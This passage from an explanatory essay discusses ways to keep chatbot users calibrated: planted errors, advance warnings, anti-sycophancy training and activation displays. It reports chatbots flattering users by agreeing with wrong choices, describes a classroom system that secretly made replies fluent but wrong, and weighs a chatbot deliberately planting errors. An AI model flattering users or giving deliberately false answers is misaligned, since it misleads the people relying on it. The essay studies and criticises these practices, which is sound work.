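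The case for the method rests on well-established findings about rare targets and feedback, but these don't show how many more real weapons screeners find because of it. To measure that, an airport would have to compare screeners who see fake weapons with screeners who don't. It would need to test both groups with weapons that are not in the system's library, because screeners might get better at recognising the stored pictures without improving much at anything else.

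A similar system could compensate for visible chatbot errors becoming rarer as developers fix them. In the earlier example, Ruth went from noticing one error in every 37 answers to one in 370. A chatbot that planted a small error in every 40th answer, and then disclosed it, could keep her checking for errors.

### Telling people about limits in advance

It would be simpler to tell people where a system fails. In a driving-simulator experiment in Germany, 47 people played a game on a tablet while travelling in an automated car. The researchers told about half of them beforehand that reflections from a large white surface, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and make the car switch to a safe mode. These participants also experienced such a malfunction during practice. The others heard only that the car had a safe mode. Halfway through the main drive, the car malfunctioned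 for some people in each group.

| Average trust among people whose car malfunctioned | Just before | Just after | End of drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew little about malfunctions | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.96 |
| Had an explanation and a demonstration | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.90 |

Trust dipped and recovered in the group that knew little, and barely changed in the other. Explaining the car's limits did not noticeably lower people's trust before the drive. But the groups had only 11 and 12 people, and the researchers found a significant dip in one group but not the other, which does not by itself show that the dips differed. They also combined the explanation with a demonstration, so we can't tell from this experiment what effect the explanation would have had alone.

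Steady trust is also not quite the goal. An ideal learner who already knew that the car had trouble with white lorries would learn little from seeing it happen, so keeping the same level of trust was reasonable. But a trust questionnaire can't show whether these people watched the road more carefully when a lorry approached. If somebody told Ruth that chatbots often get film dates wrong, she would probably take the mistake more calmly, but she might also learn even less from it about painkillers.

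Chatbots display much vaguer notices that AI can make mistakes, which most users seem to know already. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) found high awareness of AI mistakes in a representative survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Many respondents also said they checked output, for example by comparing it with other online sources. A notice that repeats a familiar fact can only serve as a reminder, and people may stop noticing it because they see it so often. This fits the trial in which such a warning made no difference to medical students' use of ChatGPT's diagnostic advice.

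A more useful notice would be about the specific answer on the screen. Blanchard and colleagues list experiments with such cues, including highlighting parts of an answer or having an AI-generated persona mention that it has no data on a question. Unlike a permanent warning, these cues can be limited to doubtful answers, if the system can identify them.

### Lessons in questioning a chatbot

Some training teaches people what to do with their doubts. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) used training to try to counter *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. The 60 participants had little experience of chatbots. They ranked items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, then gave a final answer. They did this twice before the training and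 twice after it.

Everyone watched a video about AI that warned about sycophancy. The control group then learned five general techniques for writing clear instructions. The other group learned five techniques for countering sycophancy, such as leaving their assumptions out of a question, asking for criticism and requesting evidence.

The special training did not make people's final rankings more accurate. The chatbot also repeated participants' wrong choices about as often as before, but it was less likely to put them in exactly the same positions as the participant had, with odds about a quarter of what they would otherwise have been. This drop may be partly a statistical accident, because the chatbot's rankings in the group with special training started out unusually close to the participants' own, and unusual values tend to move back towards the average.

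The experiment compared two courses that both covered sycophancy. It had no untrained group, so it can't show whether learning about AI is better than learning nothing. But it suggests why users may find it hard to correct for a system's faults. Participants began with about two wrong items in their top six, and they had no better source than a chatbot that tended to build on those mistakes. Ruth would have the same problem if she asked, "This painkiller is fine with my tablets, isn't it?" Even if she improved the question, she would still need to ask the pharmacist.

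### Showing how the system is doing

Designers can put information on the screen when people need it, instead of relying on them to remember a lesson. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, built a display of how a chatbot's behaviour drifts during a conversation. They identified patterns of activity inside a small language model that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, empathy and toxicity. Before each reply, the system measured how strongly each pattern was present.

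The 246 participants each had two ten-minute conversations, the first without a display. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned them to see no display, a fixed chart based on the chatbot's initial instructions, or a chart that changed with every message and marked the largest shift. Afterwards, participants rated how strongly the chatbot had shown each trait, and the researchers compared these ratings with the internal measurements.

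People who saw either chart were more accurate than those who saw none (*d* = 0.36), and the changing chart helped more than the fixed one (*d* = 0.32). Participants without a chart also became more confident in predicting the chatbot's behaviour, even though their ratings in the first conversation were further from the measurements after ten minutes of chatting than before. Everyday use carries the same risk of making people more confident without making them more accurate.

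The size of the benefit depends on accepting the measurements as the truth. The chart showed the same measurements the researchers used to grade participants' ratings, so people who trusted the chart had an advantage. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to combine what they had seen over a whole conversation, which takes more than copying a number. That is true of the changing chart, but it doesn't resolve cases where the chart and the conversation disagree. One participant ignored the chart and gave the chatbot the highest empathy rating because its replies were kind. The researchers counted this as a large error because the internal empathy score was negative throughout. A user might reasonably care more about what the chatbot wrote than about its internal score.

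The study also measured judgements of character, not of whether answers were true, and it didn't remove the chart to test whether people had learned anything lasting. A display that is always there can be useful without teaching. A speedometer helps drivers keep to the limit, even though it doesn't make them better at judging speed without it.

Ruth would benefit more from a display of how often the chatbot is right about each subject. Tests of such a display with ordinary chatbot users are hard to find, but we can calculate what it might save her. The four kinds of question in the earlier examples have error rates of 2%, 10%, 30% and 38%. Suppose Ruth asks one unimportant question of each kind, and that a check costs £2 and a mistake costs £12. A check is then worthwhile if the error rate is above about 17%. If she knows only that the average error rate is 20%, she checks all four answers,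 which costs £8. If she sees the separate rates, she checks only the answers about the contract and the drug, which costs £4. Mistakes in the other two add £1.44 on average, for a total of £5.44, which is about a third less.

For the real painkiller question, the display would make no difference, because she should ring the pharmacist even if it showed 1% instead of 38%. Reliability figures are most useful for questions of moderate importance, where the right choice depends on the subject. They could do harm if a reassuring average for "health" hid a weakness in drug interactions, as one AI model's overall record in Ahuja's study hid its failures in reconciling accounts.

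### What planted errors would cost

Every method that makes people warier can make them reject good advice, as the art experiment that Liu reanalysed suggests, or use a tool less, as in the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues. Wariness also takes time. The spacecraft students who had seen missed faults opened about a third more readings per minute than the others while the aid was working perfectly. That extra checking was sensible on a spacecraft, but it would be a waste of effort for film dates.

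Planted errors could distort a user's estimate of a chatbot's reliability. If the chatbot gets 5% of answers wrong and plants mistakes in another 2%, a user who counts them all will think it less reliable than it is. The chatbot can avoid this by revealing each planted error soon afterwards, so the user knows that any other error is real.

A chatbot that planted errors and later revealed them could show users how many errors they miss, which they almost never learn from everyday use. Suppose it plants 20 errors over a few months and Ruth notices 8. If she notices real errors equally often, she catches 40% of them. If she also noticed four real errors in 200 answers, there were probably about ten, so the real error rate was nearer 5% than 2%. For this estimate to work, the planted errors would have to be as hard to spot as the real ones. It would also need separate figures for each subject,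 because Ruth notices most wrong film dates but hardly any wrong answers about drugs.

But a company can't decently plant false answers about drugs, even briefly. If a million people each asked five questions a day and the chatbot planted an error in one answer out of 50, it would give 100,000 false answers a day. If users missed only 1% of the corrections, about 1,000 people a day would be left with a false belief that the company had given them on purpose. The true share could be far higher. In the phishing trial, 37% to 51% of visits to the lesson ended immediately, depending on its format, although tracking blockers may account for some of these.

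Secrecy makes the ethical problem worse. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a course in which students built their own chatbots. A second AI model graded each student's instructions to the chatbot for clarity, specificity and coherence. If any grade was low, the system rewrote the chatbot's replies to be fluent but wrong. Students couldn't switch this off, and nothing on the screen showed it was happening. The researchers argued that students have to observe mistakes to learn about hallucinations, and secrecy made the mistakes realistic.

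Aside from whether it is right to deceive children, the design risks teaching them something false. The planted errors stopped once a student's instructions were good enough, so a student could reasonably conclude that poor instructions cause chatbots to make things up and that a well-instructed chatbot can be trusted. But real chatbots also give wrong answers to clear questions. Anyone who plants errors chooses a pattern for them, and users may learn that pattern instead of the intended lesson.

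Some of these objections disappear if people agree to the planned failures beforehand. Airport screeners can know that fake weapons will appear without knowing when, and Ruth could switch on a similar setting for trivial questions. But the spacecraft experiments suggest that people may not apply what they learn from trivial errors to serious ones, even when the trivial errors are planned.

Practice cases would let a trainer use serious errors without putting anyone at risk. Ruth could ask a chatbot about an invented patient's medicines, decide what the patient should do, and then hear from a pharmacist which answer was wrong and why it had looked convincing. A few of the answers should be right, so that she doesn't learn to reject everything. Knowing that the patient was imaginary might make her less careful than in real life, but she could still practise the step that would protect her,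 consulting somebody who knows before taking the tablets.
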